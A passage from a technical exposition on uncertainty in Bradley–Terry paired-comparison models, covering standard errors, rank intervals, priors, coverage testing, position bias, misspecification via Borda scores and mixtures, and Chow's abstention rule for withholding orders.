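$$\frac{\partial p_{XZ}}{\partial p_{XY}}=\frac{p_{XZ}(1-p_{XZ})}{p_{XY}(1-p_{XY})}.$$

The sensitivity in the example is about 22, so an error of one percentage point in the known preference becomes roughly 22 points in the inferred one, as long as the errors are small. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit in any model that turns utility differences into probabilities through a smooth, symmetric curve running from 0 to 1, which includes Thurstonian models.

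The problem is confined to strong preferences. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the area formula implies that sensitivity would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. The two trained models also differ by more than a small amount, since a win rate of 99.99% means a utility gap of 9.2 and 98.01% means a gap of 3.9. But ordinary samples can't reliably separate the two rates. Someone who chooses X 98.01% of the time still has a 13% chance of choosing it a hundred times in a row.

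### Intervals for differences and for ranks

Published rankings often give every option its own interval, but those intervals depend on how the analyst fixed the zero of the scale. The table gives standard errors computed from the twenty original choices among A, B and C.

| Option | C at 0 | A at 0 | Utilities sum to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 0 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| C | 0 | 1.02 | 0.50 |

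C looks perfectly measured in the first column and worst measured in the second, although both columns use the same data. The standard error of A minus C is 1.02 under every convention.

Readers also can't recover that 1.02 from the single-option errors in the last column. Treating the errors of A and C as independent gives $\sqrt{0.57^2+0.50^2}=0.76$, which is too small. With C's utility fixed at zero, the same calculation for A minus B gives 1.21, which is too large, since the correct value is 0.79. Anyone publishing utilities should therefore include the intervals for the differences, or the full covariance matrix so that readers can compute them.

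With many options and an even random schedule, the single-option errors become easier to use. Gao, Shen and Zhang, in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, fix the sum of the utilities at zero and show that the error in an option's utility is approximately

$$\hat u_i-u_i\approx\frac{\text{wins of } i-\text{expected wins of } i}{\text{total information on } i}.$$

A shortcut computes an option's standard error as one over the square root of that option's own information, which treats every other utility as known. With many opponents, this works because the errors in their utilities largely average out. The three-option example has too few opponents for this, and the shortcut gives A a standard error of 0.79, while the full calculation gives 0.57.

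Gao and colleagues use this result to build an interval for an option's rank. A rank depends on all the options at once, so the method needs an interval for each of them:

1. Give the option of interest the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors.
2. Give each of the others a wider interval, of slightly more than $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard errors, so that all of them are very likely to be right together.
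3. Count the options whose intervals lie entirely above that of the option of interest, and call the number $n_1$. Count those entirely below, and call it $n_2$.
4. Report every rank from $n_1+1$ to $n-n_2$.

If three of twenty options lie clearly above and ten clearly below, the option ranks somewhere from 4th to 10th. Gao and colleagues prove that this range contains the true rank with probability at least 95% as the number of options grows. (Their printed interval for the option of interest multiplies 1.96 by the square root of the information. Their own theorem requires dividing by it.)

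The wider intervals reduce the chance of errors across many pairs. If each of the 190 pairs among twenty options has its own 95% interval, nine or ten of those intervals will miss the true difference on average. But the extra width makes options harder to distinguish. A hundred answers give each option an average of ten comparisons. If those comparisons are near-even, each standard error is about 0.63, and two utilities must differ by roughly 2.8 before their intervals stop overlapping. With a difference that large, the better option wins 94% of the time. Most rank intervals will therefore be very wide unless the person's preferences are extremely strong.

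### Priors and posterior draws

Confidence intervals of this kind don't work for option D, which beat A in all 5 choices. The estimated probability that D beats A is 1, so the estimated information is zero and the standard error is infinite. A Bayesian analysis still gives an interval, because it multiplies the likelihood by a prior. Rescaling the product to a total probability of one gives the posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of it.

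For a single pair, the usual prior is a Beta distribution over the choice probability. With a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, the posterior mean is the share of wins after adding $a$ imaginary wins and $b$ imaginary losses. Beta(1,1) treats all probabilities as equally likely beforehand, and D's five wins then give a posterior mean of 6/7. Beta(5,5) puts 95% of its weight between 0.21 and 0.79, and the same five wins give a mean of 10/15.

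| After D wins 5 of 5 against A | Beta(1,1) prior | Beta(5,5) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of choosing D | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.54 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.87 |
| Mean utility difference | 2.28 | 0.75 |
| Probability that D has the higher utility | 98% | 91% |

This result depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who orders two options only when the 95% interval excludes even odds would place D above A under one prior and decline to order them under the other. Both priors are defensible, but Beta(5,5) is better suited to comparing two similar wines and is a poor choice for comparing a lottery ticket with a salary.

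A completely flat prior, which treats every utility difference from minus to plus infinity as equally plausible, does not avoid the choice of prior. D's likelihood stays close to 1 out to infinity, so the posterior's total is infinite and it cannot be rescaled to total 1.

With several options, an analyst can't simply give each pair its own Beta prior, since the model ties the pair probabilities together. Common choices are a normal distribution for each utility or a gamma distribution for each strength. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (2017) is devoted to this choice. An independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$ changes the score equation to

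$$\text{wins of } i-\text{expected wins of } i=\frac{u_i}{\tau^2}.$$

An option that wins every comparison now gets a finite utility, because the left side can stay positive. Maximizing the posterior under this prior is the same calculation as ridge regression, which penalizes large utilities.

The next table is for a single pair, with a normal prior placed directly on the utility difference. It shows the most probable difference and the corresponding choice probability.

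| Prior standard deviation | 5 wins in 5 | 80 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 (76%) | 1.31 (79%) |
| 3 | 2.74 (94%) | 1.38 (80%) |
| 10 | 4.67 (99%) | 1.39 (80%) |

The prior has little effect on an estimate from a hundred choices with losses on both sides, but a substantial effect on one from five one-sided choices. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, explain that when no finite maximum likelihood estimate exists, the strength of the prior or penalty mainly determines how large the estimate becomes. They also mention another remedy, Firth's correction, which for a single pair amounts to adding half a win to each side, turning 5 out of 5 into 92%. For larger problems, the function it optimizes is generally not concave, so a program may stop at a local maximum instead of the global one.

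A simple check is to refit the model under two or three reasonable priors. If the ranking or an interval changes materially, the analyst should report the change along with the result.

Analysts usually summarize a posterior by drawing random samples from it. For the A, B, C chain, they can do this without a special algorithm. With Beta(1,1) priors on the two compared pairs, they draw a probability for A over B from Beta(9,3) and one for B over C from Beta(7,5), convert both to log-odds, and add them. Repeating this thousands of times gives a mean gap between A and C of 1.58 and a 95% credible interval of about −0.2 to 3.5. This interval differs from the earlier one of −0.21 to 3.79 because of both the prior and the posterior's skewness. About 96% of the draws place A above C.

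When the comparison graph has loops, the posterior can no longer be calculated separately for each pair, so programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the simplest version, the program starts from any set of utilities and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the posterior density rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. After many steps, the program visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Users run several chains from different starting points and check that the results agree.

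Each draw is a complete set of utilities, so the same draws can be used for every calculation. Subtracting two utilities in each draw gives an interval for their difference, and sorting the utilities in each draw gives a distribution over ranks.

### Testing predictions and testing intervals

A model's choice probabilities and its intervals can each be wrong, and they need different tests. The probabilities are calibrated if options given an 80% chance of being chosen are chosen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The 95% intervals have correct coverage if, over repeated datasets, they contain the true utility difference 95% of the time.

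The analyst can test the predicted probabilities against real data by setting some pairs aside, fitting the model to the rest, and sorting the predictions for the missing pairs into bands. The analyst then compares the probabilities in each band with the rates at which people made those choices. Setting aside whole pairs is a harder test than setting aside single choices, because the model must then predict each missing preference from comparisons involving other options. The test also needs plenty of data, because a hundred independent choices with a true rate of 80% will usually produce an observed rate anywhere between about 72% and 88%.

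Checking interval coverage requires simulated data, because nobody can observe a person's true utilities. The analyst chooses a set of utilities, simulates choices on the planned schedule of comparisons, refits the model, and records whether each interval contains the utility used in the simulation. After a thousand repetitions, the share of intervals that do estimates the coverage.

For a single pair, coverage can be calculated exactly. Suppose a person chooses option A over option B with probability 80% and makes ten choices. The 1.96-standard-error interval contains the true utility difference in 86% of datasets and misses it in 3%. In the other 11%, one option wins all ten choices and no interval exists. Reported coverage is 96% if the analyst drops these failed datasets and 86% if she counts them as misses, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the failure rate.

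A model can pass either the calibration test or the coverage test and fail the other. If a program accidentally stores every answer twice, the estimated utilities and predicted probabilities don't change, so the predictions can remain well calibrated. But the apparent information doubles, so the standard errors shrink by a factor of 1.4, and in large samples the coverage of a 95% interval drops to 83%. Respondents who remember and repeat their earlier answers can have much the same effect.

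Predictions from best estimates alone tend to be overconfident, even when the intervals around those estimates are sound. The 86% prediction for A over C uses only the best estimate of the gap. Averaging over the whole range of plausible gaps lowers it to about 82%, because the curve flattens at high probabilities, so widening the gap raises the prediction less than narrowing it by the same amount lowers it.

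Credible intervals should also be checked on simulated preferences that the prior treats as unlikely. If the simulated preferences are drawn from the prior itself, a correct program's 95% intervals have 95% coverage on average, by construction, but coverage for a particular preference can be far lower. For example, consider a person whose true rate of choosing D is 95%, observed over five choices. Under a Beta(5,5) prior, the interval ends at 0.87 even if the person chooses D all five times, so no possible dataset gives an interval containing the true rate, and coverage is zero. Under a Beta(1,1) prior, it is 98%.

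Han and colleagues ran such simulations for large networks, repeating each one 1,000 times. On their evenly sparse random graphs with 2,048 to 16,384 options, average coverage over 500 sampled pairs was close to 95%.

They also tested a much less regular network of professional tennis matches from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. They fitted the model to the real results, treated the fitted utilities as the truth, and simulated new results for the same matches. For nine chosen pairs of players, four of which had never played each other, coverage ranged from 93.6% to 96.4%. With a thousand repetitions, the margin of error on coverage is about ±1.4 percentage points, so the whole range is consistent with an exact 95%. Standard errors ranged from 0.095 to 0.638 across all pairs, so even with this much data, the 95% intervals for some utility differences were as wide as ±1.25.

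Coverage can be poor even among the options with the most comparisons. In a network of 8,192 options, Han and colleagues picked twenty and raised their chance of being compared with any other option from 0.8% to 80%. The average error in the estimated utility gaps among those twenty fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but coverage for those gaps also fell substantially, while coverage elsewhere stayed near 95%. The standard error shrank faster than the bias from poorly measured opponents, and the interval formula does not include bias.

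Their example of two options that each meet all the others $L$ times shows the size of this effect. The estimated gap between those two has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{(n-2)L}$ and a bias of about $3/(4L)$. With 2,048 options and $L=100$, the bias is 1.13 standard errors, which reduces the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 80%. With $L=50$, coverage is about 64%. Adding more opponents makes coverage worse because it narrows the interval without removing the bias.

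None of these results covers surveys with twenty options and fifty answers. Gao and colleagues checked the normal approximation with plots and found that it fitted well from 500 options upward, but each option in the 500-option run was compared with about 240 others. Li and Xu, writing about preference surveys, note that a limited number of responses makes large-sample theory for maximum likelihood doubtful. A researcher with a small survey has to simulate that survey's comparison schedule, using preferences of plausible strength, to learn how reliable the intervals are.

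### Errors that no interval includes

Both kinds of interval assume that the model is correct, that the choices are independent, and that the schedule of comparisons does not depend on the answers. They do not account for error from an incorrect model, from adaptive scheduling, or from respondents who differ systematically from the people the analyst wants to describe. Collecting more data narrows the intervals but does not remove these errors.

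Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, shows this with an advantage that depends on position, such as playing at home or appearing first on the page. The extended model adds a term $\gamma$ to the utility difference in favor of the option with the advantage. In Yan's simulation, every pair met once, and the lower-numbered option always had the advantage. The plain Bradley–Terry model's largest utility error rose quickly with $\gamma$ and did not shrink as the number of options grew, while the extended model's error barely changed with $\gamma$.

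If two options have equal utility, the same one is always shown first, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, people choose the first option 62% of the time. After a thousand choices, the plain model typically reports a utility difference of 0.5 with a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.63, which excludes the true value of zero. The extended model can't correct this error, because data collected in a fixed order can't separate the effect of position from preference.

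Showing each option first half the time removes the false difference between equal options. For unequal options, it leaves a small distortion that a larger sample does not remove. A true difference of 1.5 appears as about 1.42, because averaging over the two orders pulls the observed rate toward one half.

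## What the estimates mean when the model is false

An analyst can correct for an advantage such as appearing first on the page by adding one term to the model. Sometimes no such correction works, because no set of utilities comes close to matching how often people choose each option over another. The fitting program still returns utilities with narrow intervals, but what they measure then depends on which pairs people compared.

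### When no single scale fits

Write $p_{AB}$ for the rate at which people choose A over B. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that, for every three options,

$$p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12 \ \text{ and }\ p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}).$$

The Bradley–Terry model implies that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least as often as A is over B and as B is over C. This follows because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The same condition holds in every model where the choice probability is an increasing function of the utility difference, including Thurstone's Case V. If people's choices violate this condition, switching to another of these models won't help.

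Cyclic preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a third of a group ranks A over B over C, a third ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Each person is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If people face all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting utilities are equal, as they would be for a group that chose by flipping coins.

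A mixed group can also violate the condition without any cycle, but only if its members disagree about the order. If they all rank the options the same way and differ only in how consistently they choose, the pooled rates still satisfy it. A single source of choices can also violate it when some options produce more variable impressions than others, as in Thurstone's handwriting example, where judges disagree widely about one specimen.

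### One population, several winners

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people rank A over B over C, 30% rank B over C over A, and 10% rank C over B over A. Each choice is made by a randomly drawn person, who follows their own ranking. A then beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90%, and A beats C 60%. A majority prefers A to each rival, but strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time.

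The table shows what the Bradley–Terry model predicts when fitted to unlimited choices from different sets of pairs. People faced each pair in a set equally often.

| | True rate | All three pairs | A–B and A–C | A–B and B–C | A–C and B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% | 60% | 93% | 60% |
| Order | | B, A, C | A, then B and C tied | A, B, C | B, A, C |

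When the model is fitted to all three pairs, B has the highest estimated utility, 0.15 above A's and 1.17 above C's. If each pair meets once, A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 times on average and B wins 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 times. The model reproduces those totals, as the score equations require, but its prediction for each pair is wrong by 14 percentage points.

If the data include only A–B and A–C comparisons, A comes first and B ties with C, because B and C have the same record against A. These data contain no sign that 90% of people prefer B to C.

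More data will not reconcile these results, even though both analysts sampled the same population. With 10,000 choices on each of the three pairs, the model's 95% interval for B's utility minus A's is 0.11 to 0.18. With 10,000 choices on each of A–B and A–C only, the interval is −0.45 to −0.37.

Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore put either A or B first without leaving any pair out. The fit weights each pair by how often people compared it, so asking about A–B more than one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs puts A first. No schedule can put C first, because the top option's expected wins are always at least half its comparisons, and C wins no more than 40% of its comparisons with either A or B.

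Data from the three-pair schedule can at least show that the model is false. The true log-odds around the triangle sum to 2.2, while the model requires zero, and with fifty choices per pair the difference is about 3.5 standard errors. Data from either two of the pairs alone can't show this, because the model fits each two-pair schedule perfectly.

### Why the fit follows Borda scores

An option's Borda score is its average rate of being chosen against all the other options. Here the scores are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for C, which is also the order of the utilities when people face every pair equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders always agree under three assumptions:

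- The data are unlimited, so the choice rates are known exactly.
- The schedule draws pairs uniformly at random.
- Each option can take any utility, independently of the others.

The score equations give a short proof. Add one half to both sides of the equation for option $i$, to stand for a comparison of $i$ with itself:

$$\tfrac12+\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{1+e^{\,u_j-u_i}}.$$

The sum on the right now runs over every option, so it is the same increasing function of $u_i$ for every $i$. A larger left side therefore requires a larger utility, and the left side is largest for the option with the highest Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue by contradiction instead, and their proof also covers fits that penalize large utilities equally for all options.

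Zermelo used essentially the same algebra to prove that utilities have the same order as win totals in a balanced tournament. The newer result makes explicit that the choice rates can come from any source. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's data, such as who is choosing, their mood or the instructions they received.

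In their simulation, each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an option is $a$. From 0.8 upward, it is $2a$ for half the choices and zero for the other half, so the average is still $a$. The option at 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as that of the option at 0.45. Options just below 0.8 have the highest Borda scores, near 0.9. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda scores.

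The theorem concerns only the order of the options, so gaps between utilities need not be proportional to gaps between Borda scores. Its second assumption, an even schedule of comparisons, is the easiest to break. In the three-group population, an uneven schedule can put A first even though B has the higher Borda score.

### A compromise or an accidental election

Borda scores come from a well-known voting rule that scores each option by the share of the other options a voter ranks below it, averaged over voters. B is the first choice of 30% of the population and the second choice of everyone else, while A is first for 60% and last for 40%. Someone who wants an outcome that nobody ranks last has a good reason to choose B. Borda scores also don't depend on how strongly people feel, so a few people with extreme preferences can't dominate the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering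 to such people could be quite dangerous.

But most people in this population prefer A to B, and an analyst who fits a Bradley–Terry model has usually not decided to overrule them. Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot trained on students' choices between answers. Most of these students come from richer families and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students. If they make up 80% of users, other content wins four to one, however much the grant matters to the remaining 20%.

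The fitted utilities don't necessarily track average benefit. In the original version of the three-group example, A is worth 10 to the 60% of people who like it and nothing to anyone else. B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, but the fit places B above A, which has more than twice its average benefit.

Now suppose A is worth only 4 to its supporters. Nobody's ranking changes, so every choice rate stays the same, but A's average drops to 2.4 and B has the highest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such choices can always order options by average utility, even with unlimited data, so this failure is not specific to the Bradley–Terry model. They also show that the Bradley–Terry fit does get this order right if utilities vary around their averages independently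 and in the same way for every option, with a mild restriction on the shape of the noise. The three-group population violates this condition because opinions of A vary far more than opinions of B or C.

Defending B as a compromise is reasonable when the analyst has chosen Borda's rule knowingly and asked about every pair equally often. This defense does not apply to records in which popular pairs are compared more often, because the resulting order may not match the order of the Borda scores. Borda's rule also lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences, which is a particular concern for public rankings.

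### Options that should not matter

If C is dropped from the survey, A beats B by 60 to 40 and has the higher utility. If C is included and people face all pairs equally often, B moves ahead of A, even though C has no chance of winning and nobody has changed their mind about A or B. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, adding C would not change the gap between A and B, apart from random error, but when the model is false, anyone who can add options can influence the order of the others.

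Even a perfect fit to pairwise choices doesn't justify predictions about larger menus. Those predictions rely on Luce's Choice Axiom, which keeps the ratio between two options' chances fixed whatever else is on the menu. In the standard counterexample, a commuter can take a car, a red bus, or a blue bus that differs from the red one only in color. The commuter splits evenly between any two of the three, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly with equal utilities. Luce's axiom then predicts that the commuter will choose the car one third of the time when all three are available. More plausibly, the commuter will still choose the car half the time, and the buses will share the other half. Fang and colleagues note that researchers often use the axiom anyway because it keeps the mathematics tractable.

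With a small change to the example, the model also fails for pairs. Suppose the blue bus gives each passenger a coin. The commuter now takes the blue bus over the red one 99% of the time, but still splits about evenly between the car and either bus. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the blue bus to beat the car at least 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to all three pairs equally, predicts that the blue bus beats the car 68% of the time instead of about 50%, and the red bus 81% of the time instead of 99%. The coin decides the choice between two nearly identical buses but hardly affects the choice between a bus and a car, and a single utility per option can't represent that.

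### Learning the curve

Sometimes a single utility scale exists and the model is wrong only about the curve that converts utility differences into choice probabilities. Suppose people choose as in Thurstone's Case V, with A beating C 99% of the time, B beating D 88% of the time and D beating C 88% of the time. If the survey covers only those three pairs, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats B 65% of the time, while the true rate is 49%.

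*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve from the data, so it need not be chosen in advance. The method starts with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and sorts the observed pairs by estimated utility difference. It then fits a curve that never falls, merging neighboring pairs whose observed win rates are out of order. The utilities can then be refitted with the new curve, and the two steps alternate.

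In simulations where the true curve was Cauchy, the method predicted unseen pairs better in many cases. When Yamasaki generated data from a true Bradley–Terry model, the method did better only where data were scarce. That part of the improvement therefore comes from making extreme estimates less extreme rather than from correcting the curve.

The new method's gains on sports data are limited. In every split of the tennis data, both models did worse than predicting 50% for every pair, which gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. On 2025 men's matches, with 30% of the observed player pairs used for fitting, the new method cut the error on the other pairs from 0.40 to 0.34. On baseball data, it helped only when a tenth of the pairs were available for fitting.

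Learning the curve has other drawbacks. Refitting the utilities is no longer a concave problem, so a program may miss the best solution, and too many rounds lead to overfitting. The fitted curve can reach 0 or 1, which often leaves the log-likelihood of new data undefined. It can also be flat around a utility difference of zero, so options with different utilities can tie at 50%. Yamasaki considers such ties an advantage when there are too few data to order a pair. He ranks options by the Borda scores of the fitted probabilities.

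The method keeps one utility per option, so it can't represent the three-group population either. After its first update, it matches the true rates of 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C, but it predicts an even split between A and B. The Borda ranking still puts B first.

### Modeling the disagreement

A mixture model assumes several types of people, each with their own utilities. If type $h$ makes up a share $\omega_h$ of the population, then

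$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\sum_h \omega_h\,\frac{e^{u_i^{(h)}}}{e^{u_i^{(h)}}+e^{u_j^{(h)}}}.$$

Three types with very consistent choices can match the three-group population as closely as one likes, but inferring the types from the choices is difficult. With two types, there are fewer pairs than unknown parameters unless there are at least five options, and even then the data may not determine the parameters. For example, if half the population has any given set of utilities and the other half has the same utilities with the signs reversed, every pair splits exactly 50–50, and we could not learn what either half wants even from unlimited choices. Fang and colleagues describe models with several types as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

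Asking people to choose among three options can reveal differences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A. In a second population, half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations. But if people choose their favorite of the three, nobody in the first population picks B and nobody in the second picks A.

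*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a theorem, credited to Qin and colleagues, that pairwise choices cannot identify the types and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. This applies to anonymous choices pooled from many people, but it is too strong as a general rule. If the analyst records who made each choice, a consistent person who compares all three pairs of three options reveals a complete ranking of them, so keeping respondents' identities is an easy precaution. Even a successful mixture model produces several scales, and combining them into one ranking again requires a voting rule.

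Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a simpler method, distributional preference learning. One version gives each option a mean and a spread, much as Thurstone did. A mean of 25 and a spread of 100 for A, 0 and 1 for B, and −1.8 and 1 for C would reproduce the three-group rates to within a percentage point. A then ranks first by mean but last by a low percentile of each distribution, a cautious rule that they tested on reward models for chatbots. The large spread at least shows that opinions about A are divided.

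### Estimating each pair directly

An analyst can also drop the utility scale and estimate each pair's choice rate separately. This reveals cycles and requires no assumption about how the rates are related, but twenty options produce 190 rates to estimate. Estimating each to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 choices per pair, or about 18,000 in total. Fang and colleagues describe methods that need fewer choices. These methods replace the utility scale with another assumption about the table of rates, then fill in the missing entries.

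The analyst has to choose a rule to turn the finished table into a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that such a table is enough to apply Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and the maximin rule. Copeland's rule counts an option's majority wins minus its majority losses, and the maximin rule judges an option by its worst result. In the three-group population, both Copeland's rule and the maximin rule choose A. The table is not enough to find the option with the most first-choice votes, because populations with different first choices can produce identical tables.

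An analyst who wants only Borda scores needs far fewer choices. Comparing each option with about 96 randomly drawn opponents estimates its score to within 10 points. For twenty options that takes about 960 choices, since each choice counts toward two options. Fang and colleagues note that counting methods like this one don't use indirect comparisons but are robust and easy to compute.

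## Rules for withholding a value or an order

A fitted Bradley–Terry model supplies a utility for every option and therefore an order for every pair. An analyst who abstains leaves some of these out, and there are four different reasons for doing so:

- **The data leave the value undetermined.** D beat A in all 5 choices, G beat A in all 3, and neither met anyone else. Only new comparisons that give D and G some losses, or set them against each other, can order them.
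- **The interval is too wide for the decision.** More choices of the same kind will narrow it.
- **The model fits badly.** More choices only narrow the interval around a misleading number, so the analyst needs a different model or a separate estimate for each pair.
- **The options may be incomparable.** The person may have no preference between them for the choices to reveal.

The analyst should look for undetermined values before fitting any prior, because a prior can hide them. Suppose X beat Y in ten of ten choices, W beat Z in ten of ten, and no choice links the two pairs. With independent normal priors of standard deviation 1, the posterior probability that X has a higher utility than Z is about 97%. That figure assumes that both pairs were drawn from the same population of options. If X and Y are bad wines and W and Z are good ones, it is far too high.

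### Even odds from knowledge and from ignorance

If a person chooses A over B in 500 of 1,000 choices, or in one of two, the estimated chance of choosing A is 50%. With 1,000 choices, the 95% interval for the utility difference is ±0.12, so she is close to indifferent. With two, it is about ±2.8, and she might have almost any preference.

To tell these cases apart, the analyst can decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. Suppose any difference within ±0.2 is negligible, which corresponds to choice rates between 45% and 55%. The analyst reports that the options are nearly equal if the whole interval lies inside that band, and that their order is unknown if the interval extends well beyond the band on both sides. For an evenly split pair, it takes about 385 choices for the interval to fit inside the band.

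The order of two items can also be well established when their utilities are nearly equal. If A wins 5,200 of 10,000 choices against B, A almost certainly has the higher utility, but the interval for the difference runs only from 0.04 to 0.12.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for abstention in 1957, for machines that recognize written characters. Suppose a wrong order costs 1, a right order costs nothing, and abstaining costs $c$. Let $p$ be the posterior probability that A has a higher utility than B. Placing A above B then has an expected cost of $1-p$, and placing B above A has an expected cost of $p$. The cheapest decision is

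$$\begin{cases}\text{A above B} & \text{if } p>1-c,\\ \text{no order} & \text{if } c\le p\le 1-c,\\ \text{B above A} & \text{if } p<c.\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that one utility exceeds the other, which differs from the probability that the person will choose A next time. In the example with 10,000 choices, $p$ is nearly 100%, while the probability of choosing A next time is 52%.

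With a flat prior and an approximately normal posterior, $p$ is the normal probability below the estimated gap divided by its standard error. For the twenty choices among A, B and C, a cost of 0.1 gives these decisions:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Standard error | Probability of this order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.79 | 0.96 | A above B |
| A over C | 1.79 | 1.02 | 0.96 | A above C |
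| B over C | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.74 | No order |

If B kept winning 60% of its choices against C, the analyst would need about 42 choices between them, instead of ten, before the probability reached 0.9.

When both errors carry a loss of 1, abstaining can reduce the expected loss only if its own loss is less than one half, because the more probable answer is wrong at most half the time. For errors with different losses $a$ and $b$, *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the limit as $ab/(a+b)$. Unequal losses also change the probability thresholds. If wrongly placing A above C carries a loss of 4 and abstaining still carries a loss of 0.1, the analyst needs a probability above 0.975 to place A above C, so the 0.96 in the table is no longer enough.

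*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact posterior probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The objection matters less when $p$ is far from a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with $c=0.2$ the decision is the same whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96. Near a threshold, small errors can change the decision. The exact flat-prior probability that A's utility exceeds B's is 0.98, slightly more than the normal approximation gives. At a cost of 0.03, the analyst would order the pair if she used the exact figure but abstain if she used the approximation.

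### Why these orders cannot form a cycle

Applying the rule to each pair separately might seem to risk placing A above B, B above C and C above A. This cannot happen if the posterior is normal. Write $m_{AB}$ for the posterior mean of A's utility minus B's and $\sigma_{AB}$ for its standard deviation. The analyst places A above B when $m_{AB}>k\,\sigma_{AB}$, where $k$ is a positive number that depends on $c$ (1.28 for a cost of 0.1). If the rule places A above B and B above C, then

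$$m_{AC}=m_{AB}+m_{BC}>k(\sigma_{AB}+\sigma_{BC})\ge k\,\sigma_{AC}.$$

The last step holds because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, whatever the correlation. The rule therefore also places A above C, so its orders are always transitive. In the example, $\sigma_{AC}$ is 1.02, and the other two standard deviations add up to 1.44.

Other posteriors can produce cycles. Suppose an analyst considers three rankings equally likely: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then A over B, B over C, and C over A each have a probability of 2/3. With an abstention penalty of 0.4, the analyst would accept any order with a probability above 0.6, and so would accept all three, which form a cycle. A low enough penalty prevents this. Every ranking contradicts at least one of the $k$ pairwise orders in a cycle of $k$ options, so their probabilities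 sum to at most $k-1$ and cannot all exceed $1-1/k$. With twenty options, a penalty of 0.05 or less therefore rules out every cycle.

Even without cycles, the result may not be transitive. If A is above B with probability 0.9 and B is above C with probability 0.9, the probability that A is above C could be as low as 0.8.

### Partial orders from choice probabilities

A partial order is a set of orders that is transitive and free of cycles but may leave some pairs unordered. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2011) is about programs that rank a fixed set of labels for each new case. An earlier method trained many ranking programs, calculated the share that placed one label above another, and kept each order whose share exceeded a threshold $q$. These shares can be inconsistent with one another, so the kept orders could contain cycles or fail to be transitive. The method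 therefore searched for the smallest threshold that produced no cycles, then added the orders needed for transitivity.

Cheng and Hüllermeier instead compute every pairwise probability from a single model of whole rankings. They prove that any threshold $q$ from one half upward then gives a partial order. One of their models is Plackett–Luce, which fills a ranking from the top, choosing each option from those remaining with probability proportional to its strength. Its pairwise probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. The proof for Plackett–Luce uses the fact that a probability above $q$ means a ratio of strengths above $q/(1-q)$, which is at least 1. If A's strength relative to B's and B's relative to C's both exceed this number, then A's strength relative to C's exceeds its square, and therefore the number itself.

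In the running example, a threshold of 70% requires a strength ratio of 2.33. A's strength is 4 times B's and 6 times C's, but B's is only 1.5 times C's, so the rule ranks A above B and C and withholds an order between B and C, as Chow's rule did.

The two methods respond differently to more data. If the same proportions came from 1,000 choices per pair, the evidence that B has a higher utility than C would be overwhelming, but the estimated choice rate would still be 60%, so the threshold would still leave B and C unordered. Leaving them unordered makes sense for predicting a single new ranking, in which C may well come out above B, but it is a mistake when the goal is to learn which option has the higher utility.

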